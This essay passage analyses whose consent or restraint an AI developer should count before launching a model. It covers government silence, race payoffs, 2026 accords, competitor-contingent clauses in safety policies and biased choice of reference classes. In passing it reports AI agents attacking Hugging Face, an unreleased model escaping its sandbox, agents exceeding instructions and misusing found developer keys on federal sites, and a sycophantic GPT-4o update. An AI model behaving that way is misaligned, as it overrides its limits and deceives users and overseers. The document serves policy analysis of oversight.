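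### What a government's silence means

A government that has not objected to a model's launch may have examined the model and found nothing wrong. It may also have no legal power to intervene, be unable to agree on a position, or not know the model exists. Suppose a government would object to 84% of the harmful models it examined and 16% of the beneficial ones. If it examines every model, its silence is 5.3 times as likely for a beneficial model as for a harmful one. If it examines only 30% of them, that ratio falls to about 1.3, so its silence offers little reassurance to the developer.

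A government's silence is even less convincing as consent, because a government that hasn't made a decision hasn't exercised its citizens' right to a say. The developer is legally free to launch, but it can't claim that the public has agreed.

A government can also act without letting its citizens see what it has done. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced AI models by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished on time but would not say whether they would publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described a White House meeting that week with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies. Officials can have good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping attackers from learning what the tests cover. But voters can't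 hold their government to standards they aren't allowed to read, so a company that passes such a review has weak grounds for claiming public approval.

### A government that is itself racing

A government answers at best to its own citizens, who may gain from a race that endangers everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race that carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and gives the winner a geopolitical advantage worth 1. Suppose a racing state has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and gets nothing if it loses. A third country can't win, but it would get benefits worth 0.1 from the new technology, whoever won. Both value a catastrophe at −2.

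For the racing state, compared with nobody racing, the race is worth

0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 2 = +0.125

For the third country, it is worth

0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 2 = −0.215

The racing country and the third country agree about the facts and fear a catastrophe equally, yet only the racing country should want the race. Its government may represent its own citizens well, but it can't speak for the third country.

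A government may not represent its own citizens well. National supremacy may matter more to officials than to most voters, who would share the risk. Critics of a pause reply that falling behind would hurt ordinary citizens too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". If that is right, citizens have a reason to want their government to race as long as its rival does. The argument gives them no reason to reject a pause that both countries observe.

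A developer whose country is racing to build advanced AI should obey its government's prohibitions, but it should not treat the government's encouragement as consent from everyone at risk. It could look to the governments of countries without a frontier lab to learn what people elsewhere would accept, since those countries share the risk but have no chance of winning the race.

### Scientific consensus and public support

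The October 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute proposes a ban on superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". This amounts to a reference class of scientists, who provide evidence, and the public, which has a right to a say. Either group can keep the ban in place. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

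The division roughly matches the difference between questions of fact and questions of acceptable risk, but "safely" involves both. Scientists could all agree that the chance of losing control is 1 in 2,000 and still disagree about whether that is safe. If they settled that question among themselves, they would be deciding how much risk everyone else should bear. In a clearer version, scientists would agree on an estimate of the risk, and the public would then say whether to accept it.

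The letter also does not specify which scientists count, how many of them must agree to make a consensus, or whether "the public" means one country's citizens or the whole world's. These gaps matter most when opinion is divided, because a developer could claim consensus by counting only researchers who build AI, or a critic could deny it by citing a few dissenters.

Requiring approval from both scientists and the public makes it more likely that a safe system stays banned. If each group wrongly withheld approval from a safe system 16% of the time, independently of the other, the ban would wrongly remain 29% of the time. Supporters can reply that people can correct a delay later but may be unable to correct a loss of control. This is convincing for superintelligence but much less so for an ordinary new model, so a developer shouldn't require both approvals for every launch.

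### What governments have asked of developers

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

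The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

All four layers concern how well a company checks its models. None gives the public or the government a vote on a launch, and the final layer reports to directors, whom shareholders normally elect. A developer that follows the accord will have better evidence about its model, but it will not have asked anyone outside the company how much risk is acceptable.

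The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Dutch government's published text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, but *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six governments and ten companies. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

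Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. A developer needs these to be able to stop when others object halfway through a project. But the signatories did not say whose objection should trigger a shutdown.

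The signatories commit to complying strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. This commitment has the same limit as the rule of deferring to existing institutions, because a company in a country with weak standards can comply easily. The governments, researchers and developers also promise to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. That would help if it led to shared standards, but the two countries whose choices matter most for frontier AI have not joined.

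The Paris Call gives the public more information but little direct influence. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Goodin conceded that the whole world can't vote on everything, and such laws would partly address that problem. According to the summary of his article, he suggested that international law could instead let people claim compensation when other countries' decisions harm them. Compensation would give a developer a financial reason to consider people who have no vote, but it could not make up for a catastrophe that left few people alive to claim it.

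## Whose restraint AI companies' own policies count

The signatories of the Paris Call did not settle whose objection should stop a model. AI companies come closer in their own safety policies, where they mainly count competitors. The most detailed example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its Appendix A contains three competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises to take a precaution only if competitors' position or conduct meets a stated condition.

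### Anthropic's three commitments

The two strongest commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The table lists the three situations that the appendix covers and, in the last row, one that the appendix omits.

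| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| There is "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
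| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close, and at least one can't show that its risks are contained | Nothing specific | No |

The last situation, a close race with a careless competitor, is the one people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement at the time.

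All three commitments depend on what competitors have built and how well they protect it, not on whether they think Anthropic's next model would do more good than harm. Competitors' restraint matters only indirectly. If they all decided against building a highly capable model, Anthropic would be in the lead and would have to meet the stricter standard, but the same would be true if they had run out of chips. That makes sense if the purpose is to use spare time well, since a lead gives Anthropic time whatever its cause. But a developer trying to correct for the unilateralist's curse would need to know the cause.

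The promise to delay while in the lead also can't last longer than the lead. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this commitment would usually lead to a delay of a few months at most.

### When every competitor has to comply

The second commitment depends on all the relevant competitors. Suppose there are five, and each can show strong safety measures with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The condition then holds with probability

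0.8^5 = 0.33

A majority of the five would comply 94% of the time. The gap widens as competitors are added:

| Competitors | All comply | A majority complies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 9 | 13% | 98% |

For the condition to hold even half the time with five competitors, each would have to comply with probability 0.87.

The least cautious competitor therefore determines whether the commitment binds Anthropic. If four of Anthropic's five competitors have excellent safeguards and the fifth does not, Anthropic has no obligation under this commitment to match the four. If all six companies adopted the same clause, one careless company would release the other five from their promises. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the other companies could still choose to be careful.

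A majority condition would bind Anthropic far more often, but in about 65% of the cases where a majority of the five complies, at least one still falls short. A company that fears being overtaken by a single reckless competitor would have good reason to dislike that.

The all-competitors condition can become easier to meet in two ways without a change in its wording. First, few competitors may count, because the condition covers only those that have a highly capable model or will soon have one. If only two qualify, the condition holds 64% of the time. Second, competitors' compliance may be less independent. If a single law required the same precautions of all five and had an 80% chance of being effective, all five would comply 80% of the time. A company that relies on this kind of clause has a good reason to support such a law.

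Anthropic also has to know that the competitors comply. It concedes that it often "will not have enough information" to tell whether a situation in the appendix applies and will have to use its best judgement. If it could get strong evidence about each compliant competitor only 90% of the time, the chance of establishing that all five complied would fall from 33% to 19%.

### How the starting point moved

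Anthropic has always allowed itself some freedom to respond to careless competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how that freedom grew. The original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from 2024, set a much lower bar, letting Anthropic reduce its precautions if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

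Under Anthropic's old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, the company started from a high level of precaution and could lower it if competitors did not keep up. Under the third version, from February 2026, it starts from a lower level and takes the stronger precautions only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its commitment to pause when it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also moved some stronger measures, such as security able to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

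In both versions, a careless competitor can release Anthropic from its stronger precautions, so the reversal matters mainly when Anthropic is unsure whether its competitors are careful. Suppose again that each of five competitors is careful with probability 0.8, and that Anthropic has a 70% chance of finding out the truth about each one. (This ignores cases where Anthropic has a lead.) If it keeps strong precautions unless it discovers a careless competitor, it keeps them 47% of the time. If it adopts them only after establishing that all five are careful, it does so 6% of the time. If it knew the truth about every competitor, the figure would be 33% under either rule. Anthropic now needs evidence that its competitors are careful before it adopts the stronger precautions, and secrecy between companies makes that evidence hard to get.

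Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company would not follow. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

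They also worry that some other companies could cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven others have adopted frameworks of this kind, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. If some of these companies weakened their commitments, Anthropic's condition that all competitors be careful would become harder to meet, partly because of Anthropic's own example.

The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model qualified if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July, Anthropic had specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it by as much. Since both promises to delay depend on this definition, changing it also changes when competitors begin to count.

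### Who decides and who advises

Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The company asks staff, and usually trusted outsiders, for criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Other staff have no vote, but they can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 of them see the report without redactions.

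External reviewers do not have a veto. Anthropic's policy requires it to commission an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. They have 30 days to comment and may disagree in public, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their verdict. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

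Anthropic considers competitors in these reports through what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must both approve. In the report, Anthropic must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

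Under these policies, other companies' lack of restraint counts in favour of going ahead. Whether it should count depends on the risk. If criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's model, withholding another model prevents little harm. But suppose that each of five companies has a model with a separate 0.5% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. Each company can truthfully say that its model raises the total risk only from about 2% to about 2.5%. If 2.5% is more than anyone should accept, all five make the same mistake by going ahead, and approval by each company's board would not correct it.

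### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is closer to Anthropic's earlier approach. OpenAI starts from its own required safeguards and may lower them if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. One careless competitor can therefore be enough for OpenAI to loosen its requirements, though it promises to stay more protective than that competitor.

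Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, is vaguer. The company recommends some precautions for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, but it doesn't specify how many others, or which. It reasons that certain precautions are worth much less if only one company takes them. This is a good argument when the risk is theft, because a hostile state that wants a frontier model will go to whichever company guards its weights least. Excellent security at one company achieves little if four others with equally capable models have poor security.

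The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a company that signs it do less testing of a model if the company can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, a reference model whose risks have already been found acceptable. The reference model can come from another company, provided the signatory knows enough about it. A competitor's model therefore makes a company's task easier only if that model is safe, and a company can't use a competitor's recklessness to justify less testing. The comparison can still mislead, because two models that look alike in tests may behave differently in use, and an error in assessing the reference model carries over to every model that relies on it.

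None of these provisions requires a company to hold back because others judged an initiative harmful.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

When companies held back in 2026, they mostly gave reasons that concerned their own models. OpenAI first halted development in July, after its agents carried out a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework.

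On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. One group of agents had found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education that turned out to be public. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had "additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again.

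Three days later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company's own researchers had raised the concerns, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Executives apparently acted on the staff's judgement. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

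OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted four weeks at most.

Anthropic drew a lesson from an accident at its competitor OpenAI. In September, in the first of his two essays on pacing, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Amodei was treating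 a competitor's failure as evidence, whereas the unilateralist's curse concerns a competitor's restraint. Appendix A contains no commitment that a competitor's accident would trigger.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage. The delay is to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improves the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says no incident prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if necessary. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research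 on making later models more capable.

Neither step depends on what competitors do. Amodei mentions them only to show how much a company gives up by waiting six weeks, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Because competitors are that close, the delay probably doesn't fall under the commitment for when Anthropic leads. It looks like extra caution that the policy allows but doesn't require. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up less than it appears to have, and the delay reveals less about its restraint.

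OpenAI published its call for shared standards on the same day. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

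Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and call this a commitment "every frontier lab should be willing to make". They say OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argue that without shared rules, cautious companies will be left behind. As Constantin notes, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company broke the rules. They therefore count every frontier company's restraint without explaining what the others should do if one refuses, even though whether a shared limit survives depends on that case.

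| Action | Reason the company gave | Whose conduct it cited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Its own models' |
| Amodei's September essay | Faster AI progress; misaligned agents | The industry's, and OpenAI's in particular |
| OpenAI's September pause | Agents exceeding their instructions | Its own models' |
| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' security concerns | Its own model's |
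| Anthropic's training delay | A higher standard of alignment and security | Its own |
| OpenAI's November call | Keeping people in control; cautious companies falling behind | Every frontier company's |

### A guard against being overtaken

Companies can reply that commitments that depend on competitors' behavior were never meant as deference. Anthropic says it fears that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. On this view, a competitor's carelessness matters because it changes what a pause would achieve, regardless of what that competitor believes about the risks.

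This describes the clause correctly, and the arithmetic of a race partly supports it. Suppose three companies are level and progress at the same speed. One pauses for four weeks, another for six, and the third never stops. The world's most advanced model then arrives when it would have anyway. If the third company pauses for two weeks, it arrives two weeks later. The shortest pause determines the delay, so a company that wants to slow the field needs all its close competitors to pause too.

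A pause can do more than slow the field. OpenAI used its September pause to cut off its models' internet access, which made its own training runs safer regardless of what Anthropic or Google was doing. Making a precaution conditional on what competitors do makes sense when the precaution is nearly useless alone, such as slowing the frontier or guarding weights that a thief could get elsewhere. It is much harder to justify for precautions that stop a company's own model from doing harm.

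Being overtaken may also do less harm than the reply assumes. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a Race to the Top, is to show that responsible practices are possible so that recruits, customers and the media push other companies to copy them. He concedes that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic can improve other companies' practices from second place, racing to stay first isn't worth it, since it also induces the others to race.

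The harm from falling behind depends on how much safer a company really is than its competitors. RogerDearnaley illustrates this in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. If AI has an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in front and a 60% chance with anyone else in front, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. But if stopping might persuade the others to slow down too, and a joint slowdown would have a 95% chance of going well, Anthropic should stop if the chance of persuading them is above 57%. If Anthropic has overestimated itself and the chance with it in front is only 65%, a 14% chance of persuading them is enough.

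The reply offers no remedy for a company that overrates its own safety, because both it and Appendix A take the company's assessment as given. A competitor that could have trained a similar model, but held back because tests on a smaller one alarmed it, would appear in the appendix only as a company that had fallen behind. Before starting its own training run, Anthropic could ask that competitor what it had found, and still keep its protection against being overtaken.

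## Choosing the group before knowing its verdict

Suppose a developer asks rival labs, academics and the public about its next model, and only the academics object. The developer then decides that the labs were the right group to ask, because academics can't build such a model. That reason may be sound. But if the developer would have cited the academics had they approved, it has left them out because of their answer.

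A developer that chooses its reference class after seeing each class's verdict recreates the unilateralist's curse inside a single company. Suppose it could defend any of five classes, and each would wrongly approve a harmful model 16% of the time, independently of the others. If the developer commits to one class beforehand, its error rate is also 16%. If it cites whichever class approves, the rate rises to 58%, because the most optimistic class now decides. This is the same as the chance that at least one of five labs acting separately would wrongly approve the model. Real classes share members, so the true figure would lie between 16% and 58%.

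This can happen without dishonesty. Gelman and Loken (2013) warn in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can mislead themselves even if they run only one analysis, because they might have run a different one if the data had come out differently. Similarly, a developer may sincerely believe its reasons for consulting one class, and never notice that it would have found other reasons if the academics had approved.

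### Shopping for approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before the launch, users in a small trial liked the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update. It began withdrawing it within days and said that launching it had been "the wrong call".

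OpenAI had a reason to discount the users' approval before anyone knew what they thought. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users would probably have liked it whether or not it was harmful. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches because of such warnings even when user trials look good, so it has decided in advance how to treat the next disagreement of this kind.

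In 1998 US government inspectors reported "IRB shopping", in which medical researchers who disliked one ethics board's review of a study went to another board without telling it about the first. According to the FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), a notice from the US drug regulator, the inspectors did not object to researchers seeking a second opinion, only to their hiding the first. The FDA considered making researchers disclose earlier reviews, and asked whether that should include favourable ones, since a rule covering only rejections might imply that rejections are more often correct.

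The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) withdrew the idea. Most of the 55 comments it received came from people with little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping for a review board, and it concluded that the problem either didn't exist or was too small to need a rule. AI developers may be no worse than medical researchers, but they can shop more easily, because a researcher has to submit a study to a formal board, while a developer can change its reference class just by thinking about the question differently.

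### The leak of the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote on leaking the Pentagon Papers among the people cleared to read them, but he might have won a vote that included outsiders. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the wider vote only after noting that the narrower one leads to what might seem "an undesirable outcome". A developer could justify almost any launch this way, by looking for a larger group whenever the first one objects.

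Widening the group can still be principled if the reason for doing so would hold however the outsiders voted. For example, American citizens were paying for the war and fighting in it, so they had a claim to a say. Another reason concerns the insiders' motives. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online critique of the 2016 paper, points out that most of the people who chose not to leak had taken part in the conduct the papers revealed. That is a reason to discount their silence whatever anyone else thought.

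A good way to test a reason for counting a group is to apply it to a case where the group's answer may be unwelcome. If citizens should have a say over official secrets that affect them, they should also have had a say before the *Progressive* magazine published how the hydrogen bomb works. They might well have voted to keep it secret. Someone who accepts the wider vote for Ellsberg but refuses it for the *Progressive* is choosing groups by their answers unless they can explain the difference.

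The wider vote would also have been impractical, because outsiders could not judge the papers without reading them, and letting them all read the papers would have meant leaking them. Ellsberg could only have guessed how informed citizens would vote, and someone who already wants to leak will tend to guess in favour. A developer with secret test results has the same problem when it guesses whether the public would consent. It could instead show the results in confidence to a small random group of citizens, provided somebody else selects them.

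### The reference class problem in probability

The term "reference class" comes from a similar difficulty in statistics. To estimate the chance that a customer will die within a year, an insurer looks at what share of similar people died within a year. But people can be similar in age, weight or medical history, and each grouping produces a different estimate.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a well-known example about a rodeo. Only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid for admission. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on all spectators, 10% based on the Boy Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. A prosecutor would choose all spectators as the reference group, while Alfred's lawyer would choose the Boy Scouts.

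A developer is in much the same position as Alfred. The chance of harm from its model might be 20% given the labs' judgement and 60% given the academics'. These figures are consistent because they depend on different information, but the developer has to make a single decision.

Some classes are plainly better guides than others. Roth and Tolbert recount how a white woman at a Washington club ordered the black historian John Hope Franklin, a member, to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black, but all of them wore uniforms, so clothing was a far better guide than race, and she could have known that before she met him. Similarly, whether a reviewer has tested the model is usually a better guide than whether they work at a university.

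Combining the classes can be better still, and in the rodeo example it settles Alfred's case. Nine Boy Scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid in total. Someone who paid must therefore be in both groups, and only Alfred is, so he paid. Real evidence is seldom this conclusive, and even here the question would still be open if eleven spectators had paid.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks for anyone who makes many predictions. If two methods often give different answers, they can check what happened in the cases where the methods differed and correct whichever did badly there. A developer could do this for common, minor harms, such as by checking whether labs or academics better predicted which safeguards users would get around. It has no such record for a launch that might cause a catastrophe, and Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains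 for single predictions.

### Weighing every actor instead

The developer could drop classes altogether. It would start with its own odds that the model is beneficial and adjust them by the likelihood ratio of every judgement it knows about. It would not have to decide whether academics are in the group, and it would never ignore a well-informed critic for falling just outside it.

This solves the problem of where to draw the boundary, but the developer still has to decide how reliable each actor is. That depends on how often similar actors have been right about similar models, so the reference class problem returns. A professor who used to work at a frontier lab could be judged by the record of professors or by that of lab staff. The developer also has to decide which opinions overlap and whom to ask, since it can't consult everyone. However well it weighs the evidence, it must separately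 count who could launch such a model and decide who has a right to a say.

Weights are also easier to bend than lists. Critics would notice if a developer left out every academic, but they might not notice if it rated five objectors as slightly less reliable than it would have before they objected. If it shifts each of the five ratios in its own favour by a factor of 1.5, the combined odds change by a factor of

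1.5^5 = 7.6

That is enough to turn odds of 2 to 1 against a model into almost 4 to 1 in its favour. A developer that stops using classes therefore has to set its weights in advance, just as it would have had to set its list.

### An actor that will ignore the vote

Bostrom and colleagues' example of five nations raises a different question about who should vote. Four of the nations will abide by the result, but the fifth will carry out its geoengineering project regardless. Fairness to the four is one reason to exclude the fifth from the vote, and maintaining the incentive to abide by votes is another.

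Excluding the fifth nation from the vote doesn't make it less dangerous. With V* = −1, the chance of a harmful project is 3% if all five nations abide by the vote. If the fifth follows its own estimate, the chance is 17%, whether or not it has a vote. If the fifth favours the project, it goes ahead regardless of the result. If it opposes the project, three of the other four must be in favour before they act, with or without its vote. The fifth still belongs in N, the count of capable actors, and a developer that left out a defiant rival would underestimate the danger.

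Losing a vote is therefore a weak threat to a nation that cares only about whether the project happens. Exclusion matters more if each additional participant adds to the harm, for example if every lab that trains a dangerous model runs its own risk of an accident. If the fifth nation votes in favour, the others need only two more votes to join in, and they wrongly do so 12% of the time. Without its vote they need three, and they wrongly join in 1.4% of the time.

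Commercial rivalry is another reason for exclusion. A lab that intends to launch regardless may vote against launching so that its rivals hold back and it has the market to itself.

A developer that leaves a defiant lab out of the vote should still read its research. It should also have evidence that the lab will defy the vote, such as a public statement or a broken promise. It should not infer defiance from the lab's opinion of the model.

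A developer may resemble the fifth nation. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) announced a group of outside advisers, mostly specialists in mental health or in how technology affects people, and said "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to The Decoder, the council unanimously opposed this in January 2026, but OpenAI had already told the council it planned to go ahead.

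The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely in March, as its advisers had wanted, after staff and some investors objected too. OpenAI's age-prediction system had also misclassified about one user in ten. The Next Web suspects the investors' objection was decisive. OpenAI had named its council before the dispute became serious, but it didn't specify in the announcement what would happen if the whole council objected.

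### A procedure

A developer can guard against choosing a convenient group in four steps:

1. Before asking anyone, write down the groups it will consult, how much each verdict will count, and what result would stop the launch.
2. For each group it includes or leaves out, give a reason that would still apply if the group's verdict were the opposite of the one it expects.
3. Have an outsider check the list, the weights and the reasons.
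4. Once the verdicts are in, work out the result again under other defensible classes, and publish all the results.

Writing the list early gives little protection if the verdicts are easy to predict. A developer whose last three models drew objections from academics can leave academics off the list for the fourth without waiting to hear from them. So the developer also needs the second step, which is to ask whether it would still exclude academics for being unable to build a model if they were enthusiastic about this one. This step extends Christensen's Independence principle from judging critics to deciding whom to ask.

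Another of Christensen's examples helps explain why an outsider should check the answer. He imagines being in a trial of a drug that damages people's algebra without their noticing. There is a 50% chance that he has taken it, so he should doubt his own answer to an algebra problem. Anyone else working on the same problem doesn't have that reason for doubt. Wanting to launch a model could distort a developer's reasoning in a similar way, and the developer might feel as clear-headed as usual.

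The developer could choose an outsider it expects to be friendly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points to financial auditing, where senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial role at a client. Checking a list of groups requires far less access than testing a model, so the developer can choose from many more people, including some who have no other dealings with it.

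The fourth step borrows from a statistical method called multiverse analysis. *Visualizing vastness* describes this as running every reasonable version of an analysis and comparing the preferred estimate with the whole range of results. Each alternative class needs a reason too, because including an unreasonable one could make a result look fragile.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer has finished a model and is considering whether to sell access through its own servers, where it can block misuse, or publish the weights so that anyone can run the model. Based on its tests, the developer puts the odds that each plan is beneficial at 4 to 1.

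It first asks a citizens' assembly how to weigh carrying out a harmful plan against missing a beneficial one. The assembly decides that the first mistake would be three times as bad, so a plan needs better than 3-to-1 odds of being beneficial. This gives the public some say over how much risk is acceptable.

Five rival labs agree to give their verdicts and abide by the result. A sixth says it will launch its own model when it is ready, whatever the others conclude. The developer leaves the sixth lab out of the vote but had already used its published research to set the starting odds. Because the five labs state their judgements openly, the developer doesn't also raise its threshold to allow for their restraint, since that would count the same evidence twice.

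The developer then writes down the chance that most members of each group would approve a beneficial plan, and the chance that most would approve a harmful one. These invented figures take into account the members' knowledge, their motives and how much their opinions overlap.

| Group | Chance of approving a beneficial plan | Chance of approving a harmful plan | Effect of approval on the odds | Effect of objection on the odds |
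|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rival labs | 90% | 50% | × 1.8 | ÷ 5 |
| 40 academics | 75% | 25% | × 3 | ÷ 3 |
| 7 safety organisations | 50% | 10% | × 5 | ÷ 1.8 |
| 3 government testing agencies | 80% | 40% | × 2 | ÷ 3 |
| 101 citizens in the assembly | 55% | 45% | × 1.2 | ÷ 1.2 |

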